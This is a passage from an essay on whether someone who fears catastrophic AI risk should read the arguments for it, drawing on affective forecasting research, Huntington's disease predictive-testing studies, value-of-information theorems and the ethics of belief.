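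Psychologists call predicting one's own feelings affective forecasting. *Immune Neglect* (Gilbert, Pinel and colleagues, 1998) reports six studies in which people overestimated how long they would feel bad after events such as the end of a relationship or an election defeat. People have mental habits that soften bad news, such as finding reasons why it was for the best, but they seldom notice these habits and so leave them out of their forecasts.

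Wilson and Gilbert (2005) describe another cause, focalism. Football fans who imagine how they will feel after a big win think only about the game and forget next week's deadlines. Marek pictures himself lying awake, but not the packed lunches, the school run or an argument about screen time, which would take his mind off AI for much of the day.

Later research has made the finding less secure. Levine, Lench and colleagues argued in 2012 that part of the error comes from how researchers word the question. People forecast fairly accurately how they will feel about an event, or immediately after it. They do worse when asked how they will feel in general some time later, perhaps because they answer as if the question were still about the event. Wilson and Gilbert disputed the analysis, but Levine and colleagues redid it with the recommended changes and got the same pattern. *Discrete and dimensional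 approaches to affective forecasting errors* (2024) reports that people in some studies predicted their feelings accurately, and in others underestimated how strong those feelings would be.

Marek could correctly predict how frightened he would feel when he thought about AI but misjudge how often he would think about it. If he were badly frightened for 20 minutes a day, or about 2% of his waking hours, a forecast of constant misery would be far too gloomy. But if those 20 minutes came at three in the morning, a forecast of poor sleep would be accurate.

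Mild distress may deserve more concern than strong distress. Happier Lives Institute's *Affective forecasting* (2025) lists the "region-beta paradox", in which intense feelings fade faster than mild ones. The usual explanation is that people do something about intense distress but put up with mild distress. Marek might see a therapist after a few terrible weeks but live for years with a low-grade worry he considered tolerable.

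*Affective Forecasting Accuracy in Everyday Life* (2026) draws on a theory that people overestimate their feelings most when they expect an event to affect them strongly and think it both likely and close. Marek expects a strong effect, but he doesn't know whether the book would persuade him, so the theory doesn't clearly predict that he is exaggerating.

Applying any of this to AI raises a further problem. A person whose relationship has ended can start to recover because the bad event is over, but a believer is waiting for something that hasn't happened, and new results may frighten her again each month. Her position is more like that of people who learn that they will develop a fatal disease but don't have it yet.

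### The test for Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease gradually damages movement, thinking and mood, usually starting between the ages of 30 and 50, and kills about 20 years after it begins. There is no cure. A child of someone with the disease has a 50% chance of inheriting the mutation that causes it, and since 1993 a genetic test has been able to show with near certainty who carries the mutation.

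Most people at risk of Huntington's disease don't take the predictive test for it. *22 years of predictive testing for Huntington's disease* (Baig, Strong and colleagues, 2016) covers 9,407 tests from all 23 British centres that offered them, and estimates that 17.4% of adults at 50% risk took the test between 1994 and 2014. The estimate depends on how common the disease is, which is disputed, and some people who weren't tested may not have known about their risk or may have had trouble getting to a clinic. Among people whose reasons the centres recorded, 70.5% wanted to reduce uncertainty and 57.7% wanted to plan for the future.

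People who decline predictive genetic testing often have reasons like Marek's. *Non-Directiveness and Authenticity in the Predictive Genetic Clinic* mentions worries about the effect on children, fear of a bad result and a decision not to know.

The people who do take the test cope better than one might expect, at least for the first year. *The Psychological Consequences of Predictive Testing for Huntington's Disease* (1992) reports on a Canadian programme that used an earlier, less exact test. People who learned that their risk had gone up were no more distressed at any follow-up than before the test, and their distress and depression declined slightly over the year. After 12 months they were less depressed and had higher well-being than people whose risk estimate had not changed. The two groups may have differed in other ways, particularly if some people in the group with unchanged estimates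 had been too anxious to take the test.

Researchers in Leiden followed people for much longer, and their results are less reassuring. They measured hopelessness in 61 carriers and 81 non-carriers on a 20-point scale. The carriers' hopelessness rose in the week after the result, fell to its lowest level after about a year and a half, then climbed again. Seven to ten years after the test, it was higher than before the test. By then the carriers still in the study were 45 on average, close to the age at which the disease usually starts. Early symptoms might explain some of the rise, but hopelessness followed the same pattern in the carriers' partners, who were not at risk.

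Even these figures probably understate how hard the news is to bear. Eighteen carriers did not return for follow-up after learning their result. Before the test, they had averaged 7.6 on the hopelessness scale, compared with 5.2 for the carriers who returned, and had more unwanted thoughts about the disease. Among non-carriers, those who dropped out had been no more distressed than the rest. It looks as though the carriers least able to cope with bad news dropped out because of it, and nobody knows how they fared. Only 56 of the original 181 people at risk took part in the last follow-up.

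Some carriers also describe benefits. NR Times' *Study sheds light on emotional toll of genetic testing for Huntington's* (2026) reports on a synthesis of eight interview studies, in which many people felt trapped by fear and uncertainty before the test and regained a sense of control afterwards. *Maintaining psychological well-being when living at risk of Huntington's disease* notes that researchers have largely ignored people who decline the test, partly because these people have little contact with health services. This is a serious gap for Marek, who needs to compare looking with not looking.

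### What people do with the result

A test result can also change a person's plans. *Limited Life Expectancy, Human Capital and Health Investments* (Oster, Shoulson and Dorsey, 2012) compared people who took the test before they were 30 and had no symptoms until at least 35. Before the test, everyone had the same chance of carrying the mutation. Afterwards, 36% of carriers and 66% of non-carriers completed a bachelor's degree, and carriers averaged one year less schooling.

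The design is far stronger than anything available on AI risk, because chance decided who inherited the mutation. Carriers and non-carriers who volunteered for the research might have differed in other ways, but Oster and colleagues found similar gaps between members of the same family. Both groups were equally likely to have finished high school, which they did before the test. Among people tested too late in life for the result to affect their education, carriers and non-carriers had about the same amount of schooling.

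Others found out when their symptoms began. Those whose symptoms began between 17 and 24 were 14 percentage points less likely to start college than people who remained healthy into their thirties, and 33 points less likely to finish. People whose symptoms began between 25 and 30 started college at the normal rate but were 14 points less likely to finish. Carriers were also much less likely to quit smoking, which makes sense if they expect the disease to kill them before smoking does. Alex reasoned similarly when he wondered whether to floss.

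Part of the 30-point gap in degrees may come from good news encouraging non-carriers to study, rather than bad news discouraging carriers. Measuring the effect of bad news alone requires knowing what carriers would have done without a result. *Impaired awareness in Huntington disease* discusses later research by the same team, which found that at-risk people are too optimistic about their health. It also found that untested people made decisions such as when to retire as if they didn't have the mutation, while people with confirmed disease behaved quite differently. If untested people also plan their education as if they didn't have the mutation, most of the gap is a response to bad news.

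This research provides less evidence about saving and having children. Retirement timing is only indirect evidence about saving. Of the British patients who gave a reason for taking the test, 23% said they took it to help them decide about having children. But carriers may avoid having children because each child has a 50% chance of inheriting the disease. A believer in AI risk has no such reason, because her child would face the same danger as everyone else's.

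### How far the comparison holds

These results are hard to apply to AI partly because the losses differ in size. A 25-year-old carrier can expect to live to about 60 instead of 80. The table shows how much life a 25-year-old would expect to lose at various probabilities of extinction over the next thirty years. It assumes that the yearly risk is constant for those thirty years and zero afterward, and that she would otherwise live to exactly 80.

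| Belief at age 25 | Expected years of life lost |
|---|---|
| 15% risk of extinction over 30 years | 6 |
| 50% risk of extinction over 30 years | 21 |
| 80% risk of extinction over 30 years | 35 |
| Carries the Huntington's mutation | about 20 |

Carriers also spend many of their remaining years ill and have about 35 fewer healthy years than other people. Someone would have to put the risk at about 80% to expect to lose as many healthy years. The fall in college completion among carriers is therefore a poor guide to what people with Dorota's estimate will do, though it may be a fair guide for people as pessimistic as Ruth.

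The test also gives a nearly certain answer, whereas experts disagree about AI. Most people took the test to reduce uncertainty, and that may be why even bad news left some of them better off. Marek could read for months and end up with an estimate of 30%, with new evidence arriving every week and clever people telling him he was wrong. He might feel more like the Canadians whose risk estimate hadn't changed than like the carriers. But he could change his mind, which a carrier can't reasonably do.

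A carrier of a genetic mutation can take comfort in the thought that her friends, and any children who didn't inherit it, will outlive her. Someone who believes the risk from AI is high doesn't have that comfort, because extinction would happen to everyone. But she can look for others who share her belief and work with them to lower the risk, which a carrier can't do about her own genes.

The people in these studies also had more help than Marek would. The Leiden clinic gave them two counselling sessions before the result and up to five afterwards, and encouraged them to bring a partner or relative. They had also chosen to take the test, while more than four in five people at risk had not. Marek already expects to cope badly, so he probably has more in common with the people who weren't tested. If he ends up with a comparably grim belief, he would probably do somewhat worse than the average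 carrier who came back for follow-up.

### Whether the change can be undone

Some people recover their calm without changing their estimate. Graf got over his earlier anxiety, and the new father who expects doom still enjoys his time with his daughter. Both still write about the subject, and someone who found it unbearable might have stopped, so they may be unusually resilient.

The Leiden results suggest that such calm may not last. The carriers' hopelessness also fell for a year and a half, then rose as the onset of the disease approached. Someone who expects a catastrophe around 2035 might feel reasonably well in 2027 and much worse in 2033. If nothing terrible had happened by 2036, she might feel better again, or she might predict a later date.

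People who once had a high estimate and gave it up are hard to find in the published accounts, probably because they have less reason to keep writing about AI. The nearest case is Jurković, who lengthened his timeline rather than lowering his p(doom). He can still learn the statistics he skipped at college, but now has to do it while working.

Non-carriers' reactions suggest roughly how it feels to learn that a danger has passed. In Canada, people whose risk had gone down were less distressed at every follow-up for a year. In Leiden, non-carriers' hopelessness dropped sharply after the result but then rose back towards its earlier level. Someone who lowers her p(doom) from 40% to 2% may be delighted for a few months and then feel much as she did before she heard of AI risk.

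The decisions she made in the meantime may be harder to reverse than her mood, above all a decision not to have children.

For Marek, then, the most likely emotional effect is a bad few weeks or months if the arguments persuade him, and little or nothing if they don't. That estimate should be higher if he is already anxious, since the carriers who disappeared after bad news had been the most distressed beforehand. How he reacted to earlier bad news is probably a better guide than how he imagines he would react to this. He could also limit the larger consequences by promising himself, before he opens the book, that he won't make any irreversible decision because of it for a year, though the promise wouldn't help him sleep much better.

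## When is examining the arguments worth the personal cost?

Marek expects to lose sleep if he reads the book. That is a reason to leave it on Dorota's shelf, but he can't tell how strong a reason until he considers how reading it might help him. Decision theorists have worked out the answer for cases where finding out does no harm and takes no effort. Their answer is a useful starting point because refusing the book makes sense only if one of the assumptions behind it fails.

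### Good's theorem

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good published a proof that a rational person can't expect to do worse by looking at free evidence before deciding. The philosopher A. J. Ayer had asked why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence to one based on less, and Good replied that people who act on more evidence can expect to choose better. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) traces the idea to a 1931 article by the Polish logician Janina Hosiasson and an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey.

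Suppose a person must choose one of several acts *a*, and can first make an observation with several possible findings *e*. Let P(e) be her probability of finding *e*. Let EU(a) be the expected utility of an act on her present beliefs, which is how good each outcome would be, weighted by its probability. Let EU(a | e) be its expected utility once she has learned *e*. Good proved that

Σₑ P(e) · maxₐ EU(a | e) ≥ maxₐ EU(a)

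The right-hand side is the value of choosing now. The left-hand side is the value of looking first and then choosing the best act given what she found, averaged over everything she might find. The difference is the value of information.

To prove the inequality, let *b* be the act she would choose now. Its present value is the average of its values after each possible finding, so EU(b) = Σₑ P(e) · EU(b | e). Whatever she finds, she can still choose *b*, so the best act at that point is worth at least EU(b | e). Averaging over the findings gives the inequality. The information has positive value if at least one possible finding would make her prefer a different act, and zero value otherwise.

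True information can lead someone to a worse choice. Pettigrew (2024), in *The value of information and the epistemology of inquiry*, imagines a person who thinks sun, wind and rain are equally likely and plans to stay in. She then learns that it isn't raining, so she goes out, but it is windy and she would have been happier at home. This is consistent with Good's theorem because, on her own probabilities, the cases in which the information helps outweigh this one.

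The proof, as Skyrms explains in *The Value of Knowledge*, assumes that looking does not change the options or their outcomes. Lighting a match to check that it is dry violates this assumption, because the match can't be used again. The person must also be certain that she will update by conditionalization, which means that her new probability for any claim will be the one she previously gave it supposing that what she has now learned was true. And she must be certain that she will then choose the act with the highest expected utility.

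Marek would learn some facts from the book, but he would mostly be thinking about arguments. Skyrms shows that the theorem still holds for someone who only thinks a question over, provided he trusts the estimate he will reach. Supposing he will end up at 15%, he must already regard 15% as the right figure. His present estimate must therefore equal the average of the estimates he might end up with. If he expects the book to raise his estimate on average, he should either raise it before he starts or conclude that the book would partly persuade him whether or not it was right. The Harvard audience's estimates rose on average during Soares's talk, so a listener who expected that had reason to do one or the other.

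### Marek's decision in numbers

Suppose that if Marek became convinced the risk was high, he would switch to half-time work to be with his children while he can. Compared with working as he does now, this gains him 30 units if the risk is high enough to justify it and loses him 20, mostly in income, if it isn't. One unit is what he would give up to avoid a week of serious distress.

Before reading anything, he guesses there is a 20% chance that the risk is high enough to justify going half-time. This is different from a p(doom) of 20%, because the level of risk that would justify the change might be 10% or 40%.

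If he changed his life now, he could expect 0.2 × 30 − 0.8 × 20 = −10, so he makes no change and gets 0. If he could inquire perfectly, he would change only when it was justified and could expect 0.2 × 30 = 6, so perfect inquiry is worth 6 units to him.

His real inquiry will be less reliable. Suppose he would conclude "high" in 70% of the cases where the risk is high enough and in 20% of the cases where it isn't. He then has a 14% chance (0.2 × 0.7) of correctly concluding "high" and a 16% chance (0.8 × 0.2) of doing so wrongly, so more than half of his "high" verdicts would be false alarms. Acting on them is still barely worthwhile, since 0.14 × 30 − 0.16 × 20 = 1.

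The calculation changes if distress follows every "high" verdict, right or wrong. With perfect inquiry, he has a 20% chance of distress and 6 units to gain, so reading is worthwhile until the distress exceeds 30 units. With his real inquiry, he has a 30% chance of distress and 1 unit to gain, so reading is worthwhile only if the distress stays below about 3.3 units, or a little over three weeks. He can expect a few bad weeks or months if the arguments persuade him, so on these numbers he should probably not read the book.

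He might also use some of his free time to campaign for better AI policy. Suppose this is worth 20 units to other people if the risk is high, and that he gives their benefit the same weight as his own (whether he owes them that is a separate question). Changing his life when the risk is high would then gain 50 units, and the threshold for his real inquiry would rise from 3.3 units to about 12.7, or three months.

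The table varies his rate of false alarms. Except in the first row, he recognises a high risk 70% of the time.

| False alarms when the risk isn't high enough | Value of inquiry without distress | Distress at which it stops paying | The same, if others gain 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, and no misses | 6 | 30 | 50 |
| 10% | 2.6 | 11.8 | 24.5 |
| 20% | 1 | 3.3 | 12.7 |
| 30% | 0 | 0 | 5.8 |

How reliably Marek would judge the arguments therefore matters as much as how badly he would sleep. Few people know their own false alarm rate, but it is unlikely to be very low. Roughly 40% of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023 put the risk above 10%. Whether the evidence supports a figure above or below 10%, at least roughly 40% of them were wrong, though some may have given the question little thought.

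The value of reading depends just as much on what he could do with the answer. If he couldn't afford to go half-time, and the best alternative gained him only 10 units at the same risk of losing 20, he would change nothing even after a "high" verdict. Reading would then have no practical value for him, and any distress it caused would make it a loss. Ivanov's client Bella, who thinks there is nothing she can do, may have been in this position before she came to her belief.

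### Beliefs that hurt

Good assumed that the evidence is free, which left out distress. *Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) reviews research on people who avoid information even when it is free and could help them. In standard economics, information is valuable only if it leads to better decisions. Golman and colleagues also consider belief-based utility, the pleasure or pain of holding a belief apart from how one acts on it, and they regard it as a legitimate part of a person's welfare. On this view, Marek is not irrational to count lost sleep as a cost.

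Some people will pay to avoid bad news. In an experiment involving two incurable infections, 5% of participants gave up $10 to avoid learning whether they had herpes simplex virus type 1. For type 2, which most participants considered more serious, 16% did so.

Economists have modeled this kind of dread. In Botond Kőszegi's model, people are less likely to seek a diagnosis when the possible illness is more serious, but they don't want to avoid news of an illness that doctors can certainly cure. In a model by Andrew Caplin and John Leahy, partial news can harm a person by leaving her anxious about something she can't resolve. That fits AI risk well, since Marek couldn't learn from any amount of reading whether a catastrophe will happen.

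Dread can also mislead people about the benefit of not knowing. Golman and colleagues point out that knowing the worst often causes less anxiety than suspecting it. If Marek is already uneasy, he should count only the distress the book would add, along with the relief he would feel if he concluded that the risk was low. A 70% chance of relief worth 2 units would raise his distress threshold from 3.3 to 8.

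People tend to avoid information more when they already suspect something bad. Women whose breast cancer symptoms are getting worse wait longer to see a doctor than women whose symptoms are steady or disappearing. But suspicion can also make an inquiry much more valuable. If Marek thought there was a 40% chance that the risk was high enough, he would be exactly undecided about going half-time. The same unreliable inquiry would then be worth 6 units instead of 1, and would be worthwhile until the distress exceeded 15.

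Marek could also borrow the book and still avoid the information in it. In a 1967 experiment, smokers listened to recorded speeches through static that they could clear by pressing a button. They were more eager to clear it from a speech denying that smoking was linked to cancer than from one saying that it was. Marek might similarly skim the frightening chapters and decide that the arguments are weak, having spent the time but learned very little.

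### Overreacting to what one reads

Marek might instead give a frightening book too much weight. Neth argues in *Rational Aversion to Information* that the possibility of such a mistake can make it rational to refuse free information, even for someone who in fact always updates correctly.

In Neth's example, Ann can bet on the second of two flips of a coin with an unknown bias, and she may watch the first flip before she decides. If she doesn't watch, no bet is worth more than zero on average. If she watches and sees heads, she should think the next flip has a 2/3 chance of heads. A small bet on heads that wins or loses $1 is then worth about 33 cents on average, while a large bet that wins $2 or loses $10 is worth −$2. But if she overreacts and becomes almost certain of heads, she will take the large bet. She should refuse to watch if she thinks the chance that she would overreact is above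 1 in 7.

Neth also proves, under fairly mild assumptions, that for anyone with any doubt about her own updating, there is some possible choice in which free information would leave her worse off. She may never have to make that choice, which makes the result less worrying.

Marek's threshold is lower than Ann's. Suppose the book might frighten him into going half-time however weak its arguments were. That outcome is worth −10 to him, while reading the book well gains him 1 unit. He should leave it alone if he puts the chance of that outcome above 1 in 11, even if he expects no distress. Neth adds that it can be sensible not to listen to a manipulative person who says only true things. An author who sincerely wants to warn people isn't a manipulator, but still chooses which truths to emphasise, as do the critics.

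Ye's *The Value of Evidence in Decision-Making* argues that more free evidence can't make a person worse off in expectation if she is certain to follow the plan that looked best before she saw the evidence, because it only adds to the plans she can choose from. She doesn't have to be sure that she will update correctly, and she can use a commitment device to hold herself to the plan.

A useful plan for Marek would depend on something other than his own alarm. "I will go half-time if the book convinces me" doesn't protect him, because he would also be convinced if he were overreacting. His promise to wait a year would protect him better, especially if a friend who isn't frightened must also agree to the change.

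### Disliking risk

Good's proof also assumes that people care only about the average outcome, weighted by probability. *Avoiding Risk and Avoiding Evidence* (Campbell-Moore and Salow, 2019) discusses a version of a well-known problem for this assumption, devised by the economist Maurice Allais. A woman holds one of 100 lottery tickets. She can take $1,000 for certain or a gamble in which ticket 1 pays nothing, tickets 2 to 11 pay $2,000 and the rest pay $1,000. Many people take the certain $1,000. But if tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing under either option, many people prefer the gamble. Both preferences seem sensible, but nobody who maximises expected utility can have both, because tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under either option and so shouldn't affect the choice.

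Someone with these preferences will sometimes refuse free information. Suppose she is about to take the certain $1,000 when a friend offers to tell her whether her ticket is among the first 11. If it is, she will switch to the gamble, and if it isn't, her choice makes no difference. Accepting the offer therefore amounts to taking the gamble she has just turned down.

The philosopher Lara Buchak developed a theory in which such preferences are rational. A person starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on her chance of getting at least that much. Under ordinary expected utility, the weight is the chance itself. A cautious person might use its square, so that a 50% chance of $10 is worth $2.50 to her instead of $5. Buchak argued in *Instrumental rationality, epistemic rationality, and evidence-gathering* (2010) that looking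 for more evidence isn't always rational in practice, because the possible gains may not outweigh the risk that the evidence misleads.

If Marek squares his chances like this, his imperfect inquiry becomes worthless, because he wouldn't risk losing 20 units even after a "high" verdict. If the gain from rightly changing his life were 80 units instead of 30, he would act on a "high" verdict. But before reading, he sees a 16% chance of losing 20 units and a 14% chance of gaining 80, and with his weights he values that prospect at −4.3. He would rather not read the book even if it caused him no distress. Someone who maximised ordinary expected utility would value the same inquiry at 8.

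This result depends on full-time work being the safe option. Suppose instead that working full-time when the risk is high counts as a loss of 30 units for Marek, because he misses years with his children that he can't get back, and that going half-time when the risk is high counts as 0. The differences between his options are the same as in the original example, but the worst outcome now comes from staying full-time. Reading the book is therefore worth about 1.8 units to him, compared with 1 for someone who isn't cautious. Many parents would probably describe the choice this way, and for them caution is a reason to read the book.

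Some philosophers think refusing free evidence is so clearly irrational that any theory permitting it must be wrong, and they count this against Buchak's theory. Neth replies that ordinary expected utility theory also permits it when people doubt that they will update their beliefs correctly.

### If accuracy were all that mattered

Buchak has also pointed out that avoiding evidence might be sensible in practice and still be a failing in someone who wants accurate beliefs. Campbell-Moore and Salow test this by judging beliefs only on their accuracy. A common measure of error is the squared difference between the probability a person gives a claim and the claim's truth value, which is 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. The philosopher Graham Oddie proved in 1997 that people who care about their average accuracy should always take relevant free evidence. Suppose a woman gives a claim a 65%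 probability, and the evidence is equally likely to move her to 60% or to 70%. Looking at the evidence lowers her expected error from 0.2275 to 0.225.

The result reverses if she is cautious in Buchak's sense, because she gives extra weight to the possibility that the evidence might move her away from the truth. Campbell-Moore and Salow adjust the accuracy score so that a cautious person still regards her own probability as the best one to hold. With squared chances, not looking then scores −0.455 and looking scores −0.470, where 0 is perfect. If such caution is rational, even someone who cares only about accuracy can be right to avoid evidence. Campbell-Moore and Salow leave open whether it is rational, and a reader who is sure that ignoring evidence is always an intellectual failing can treat their result as an argument against Buchak.

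The proof does little to justify Marek's refusal, because it applies to evidence too weak to change a person's probability much, such as one more alarming headline for someone who already follows the subject. Marek has read nothing, so a book and two replies could change his estimate a lot in either direction. He may have good practical reasons to refuse, but his opinion about AI will probably be less accurate as a result.

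### Cheaper ways to find out

Marek has more options than reading the whole book or ignoring the subject. Pettigrew points out that a person can compare possible inquiries by taking the expected benefit of each and subtracting its downsides, including the loss of whatever else he could have done with the time.

He could read a short summary instead. A summary based only on the book can't be more informative about AI than the book. Ye calls such a source a "garbling" because anyone with the original could produce an equivalent by adding noise to it. If reading took no time and caused no worry, the book would be the better choice. But the book might take ten hours and the summary half an hour. Suppose the summary lowers his chance of recognising a high risk from 70% to 60% and leaves his false alarm rate at 20%. Before counting any distress, the summary is then worth 0.4 units and the book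 1, so he should prefer the summary if avoiding the book's extra time and worry is worth more than 0.6 units to him. He should look for a summary that includes the main objections, since one that leaves them out could easily raise his false alarm rate.

He could also ask somebody he trusts. The most useful question is whether a person with his job and children should do anything differently, because he would not know what to do with a p(doom) alone. Dorota has already done the reading, but she may make the same mistakes he would.

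Two advisers could do much better than one. Suppose each is as reliable as Marek, and they agree to contact him by a fixed date only if both think he should change his life. If their mistakes are independent, both will recognise the risk 49% of the time when it is high, and both will raise a false alarm only 4% of the time when it is low. The arrangement is worth 2.3 units, more than twice as much as reading the arguments himself. He would get bad news only 13% of the time, so the arrangement would be worthwhile unless the distress exceeded about 18 units. In practice, advisers often share mistakes, especially if they have read the same books or have the same friends, so he should choose people from different circles before he knows what they think.

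A reader who would rather judge the arguments for himself can set a time limit, such as three evenings, so that he knows roughly how much time he is giving up and is less likely to go from one worrying article to the next. He should spend one of those evenings on the critics and decide the reading order in advance.

Whether he should then extend the limit depends on his verdict. In the original example, a "low" verdict leaves about a 9% chance that the risk is high enough, and a further inquiry that settled the question would be worth 2.6 units. After a "high" verdict, the chance is 47% and the same inquiry would be worth 10.7 units. Marek will probably most want to stop reading when he is frightened, but another three evenings are worth more to him then, and he will already be losing sleep.

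## Is it legitimate to spare oneself a painful belief?

In his calculation, Marek counted lost sleep as an ordinary harm and treated other people's interests as optional to include. Both choices need defending. His pain may be the wrong kind of thing to consider, and he may owe it to other people to read the book even if he would rather not.

He could refuse the book by telling Dorota that the risk must be small, because he couldn't bear it if it were large. He would then be using his pain as a reason for a belief about AI, which is very hard to defend. Or he could say that he has no idea how large the risk is and would rather not find out. Using his pain as a reason not to investigate is sometimes reasonable.

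### Pain as a reason not to believe

If you work for a very intelligent woman, her intelligence is a reason to admire her because it makes her admirable. Admiring her might also get you promoted, but that doesn't make her any more admirable. *Banks, Bosses, and Bears* (Leary 2021) uses this example to explain what philosophers call the wrong kind of reason, a consideration that makes an attitude useful without making it fit its object. Leary applies the idea to a parent whose son may have committed a murder. His fingerprints on the weapon are evidence that he did it, but the suffering the parent would feel on believing it isn't evidence either way.

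Marek's sleepless nights are no evidence about AI either. Engineers won't find an AI system easier to control because he has small children.

Philosophers disagree about whether reasons of the wrong kind, such as the benefits of a belief, can justify holding it. The default view, according to *Pragmatic Reasons for Belief* (2016), is that only evidence can. On that view, Marek's pain is a reason for him to want to believe that the risk is small, but not a reason to believe it. Pragmatists think that such benefits can be a reason to believe. *The Ethics of Belief* (2010), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives an example that makes their view attractive. A parent smells something like cannabis at home, and her teenage son says it is incense. She knows that coming to see him as a drug user would badly damage their relationship, so it may be prudent for her to withhold judgment.

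Even if the pragmatists are right, Marek gains less than he might hope. A pragmatist should count a belief's effects on other people too, and a false belief that AI is safe could lead him to vote for careless policies. He may also be unable to adopt a belief for its benefits. *There are no epistemic norms of inquiry* (Thorstad, 2022) describes an argument by the philosopher Thomas Kelly that someone who wants to go to heaven has a reason to look for evidence of God, but can't base the belief itself on that wish. Similarly, Marek can't simply decide to believe that the risk is 1%. He could only read reassuring articles until he believed it, and his wish to avoid a painful belief would be a reason to read them rather than a reason for the belief itself.

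A subtler argument is that such a painful belief needs unusually strong evidence. Leary discusses a woman who remembers her bank opening on Saturdays. Her memory may be good enough evidence if nothing depends on it, but perhaps not if she will lose her home unless she pays in a cheque by Sunday. Some philosophers conclude that high stakes raise how much evidence a person needs to justify a belief, while Leary thinks they only give her a practical reason to withhold belief. The argument applies both to believing in an AI catastrophe and to believing that there won't be one. If Marek needs strong evidence for the first belief because a mistake would bring him months of misery, he also needs strong evidence for the second because that mistake could be worse. He should then believe neither and estimate the risk as somewhere in between.

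### Pain as a reason not to inquire

Reading a book is an action, and people routinely weigh the drawbacks of their actions. Thorstad points out that we check the weather to plan a picnic as well as to satisfy our curiosity, and that a rational person considers how important a question is and how much effort answering it would take. Even Kelly, who thinks only evidence bears on what to believe, accepts that such practical considerations bear on inquiry. *Should Epistemology Take the Zetetic Turn?* also argues that the norms of inquiry are most plausibly practical. So Marek may consider his lost sleep when deciding whether to read, but he then also has to consider everything else that depends on his reading, including its effects on strangers.

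How much Marek avoids also matters. Arfini and Magnani (2021), in *Embodied Irrationality?*, think it can be rational to decline a specific piece of information if you know what you are declining and how it would make you feel. They are much more critical of people who avoid every situation in which they might learn something, even by accident, and connect this with wishful thinking and self-deception. Marek has so far declined one book. But a genetic test result stays in a clinic's files until the patient asks for it, whereas AI is in the news every week. To stay ignorant, he would have to turn off the radio, change the subject whenever his sister mentioned her reading, and keep away from colleagues who follow the field, all of which would probably make him think about AI quite often.

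### The shipowner who stopped worrying

In *The Ethics of Belief* (1877), the mathematician William Clifford imagined a shipowner about to send an old ship full of emigrants to sea. The owner had heard doubts about whether it was seaworthy, which made him unhappy, and an overhaul would be expensive. He reminded himself that the ship had survived many storms, put his trust in Providence and stopped suspecting the builders. He sincerely believed the ship was safe by the time it sailed, but it sank, and he collected the insurance.

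Clifford held the shipowner guilty of the deaths, even though the owner sincerely believed the ship was safe, because he had reached that belief by stifling his doubts instead of investigating them. Clifford thought the owner would have been just as guilty if the ship had arrived safely. He concluded that "it is wrong always, everywhere, and for anyone, to believe anything upon insufficient evidence".

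Like Clifford's shipowner, Marek wants to escape an unpleasant worry. But the shipowner could have ordered an overhaul, stood to gain if he didn't, and was risking other people's lives. Marek has no control over the danger, and it threatens his own children. Clifford didn't think such differences removed the duty to question one's beliefs, because everyone's beliefs affect other people. Even a villager who seldom speaks in the alehouse, he argued, may help to keep a superstition alive.

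Clifford also condemned people who purposely avoid books that might raise doubts, though he had in mind people protecting a belief they already hold. When an imagined critic objects that he is too busy to study a difficult question, Clifford answers, "Then he should have no time to believe." By this standard, Marek may decline to study AI risk if he also forms no belief about it, which means he can't tell colleagues that it is science fiction. Clifford might still have objected, since the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy interprets him as requiring people to gather evidence on most of the questions they consider.

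### Letting hope decide

In *The Will to Believe* (1896), the philosopher William James replied that Clifford was too afraid of being wrong. People want to believe truths as well as avoid errors, and someone who waits for complete evidence will avoid errors but also miss truths. James compared this to a general telling his soldiers to stay out of battle forever rather than risk a single wound.

William James thought people could let their hopes and fears settle a question under four conditions. The choice must be "live", meaning that both answers seem like real possibilities. It must be "forced", meaning that there is no way to avoid it, and "momentous", like a unique chance to join a polar expedition. Evidence must also be unable to decide the matter.

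Suppose Marek wants to believe that AI is safe because he hopes it is. Both answers may well seem possible to him, and the choice is momentous. But it isn't forced, because he can put the risk at 15% instead of choosing between doom and safety. He can't know today whether a catastrophe will happen, but he has evidence about how likely one is, and more arrives every month. James himself wrote that in our dealings with nature we record the truth rather than make it. Whether engineers can control a system more capable than themselves is largely a fact of this sort, which Marek's hopes won't change.

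But Marek has to choose how to act, because he will either work full-time this year or not. James noticed that people who wait for proof of religion live more or less as if it were false. Similarly, someone who suspends judgement about AI and changes nothing is living as if the risk were low. Clifford could accept that, since he allowed people to act on probabilities before they had enough evidence for a belief.

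James's argument does support one belief about AI. He describes a few robbers who loot a whole train of brave passengers. The robbers can count on one another, while each passenger expects to be shot before anyone backs him up. If every passenger believed that the others would rise with him, they would all rise, and the belief would come true. An agreement to slow down AI development works the same way, because a company that would stop if its rivals stopped has to think that they might. Hutchinson has a friend with short timelines and a high expectation of doom who stays calm by keeping to the frame of "we will win". James would probably allow the friend that hope, as far as winning depends on people's efforts. He couldn't defend the belief that AI is harmless in the same way, because people who hold it have less reason to make AI safe.

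### Reasons to excuse people

Nobody can investigate everything. In *Reflections on Deliberate Ignorance*, Kornhauser asks whether a student who fills her timetable with psychology, economics and political science has chosen to be ignorant of physics. Few people would blame her even if she has. Marek hasn't studied pandemics or nuclear weapons either. People also rely on one another's knowledge, as Kornhauser does when he calls a plumber. This works less well for AI risk, because the experts disagree and nobody can yet see who is right, whereas Kornhauser can see whether the plumber has cleared the pipe.

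Having little influence is a weaker excuse for avoiding a painful belief than it looks. Suppose a voter has a 1 in 10 million chance of deciding a national election, and the better candidate's policies would lower the chance of human extinction by a tenth of a percentage point. With 8 billion people alive, her vote for that candidate saves 0.8 lives on average. If reading about AI would raise her chance of picking the better candidate from 50% to 60%, the reading saves 0.08 lives on average. That is like a 1 in 12 chance of saving someone, which is a lot for a few evenings. But if the candidates' policies differ by a hundredth as much, the reading saves only 0.0008 lives, and if they don't differ, it saves none.

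The risk of illness is a better excuse for avoiding a painful belief. Reading about extinction might make someone who has already had a breakdown ill for months, and the people who depend on her would suffer too. Dread alone is weak evidence that someone is this vulnerable, but a previous episode of severe anxiety is much stronger.

Medical genetics goes further and recognises a right not to know. A 1997 Council of Europe convention on human rights and biomedicine requires doctors to respect patients' wishes not to be informed about their health. A woman who declines the test for Huntington's disease doesn't have to prove the result would make her ill. Kornhauser uses this kind of refusal as the model case of deliberate ignorance.

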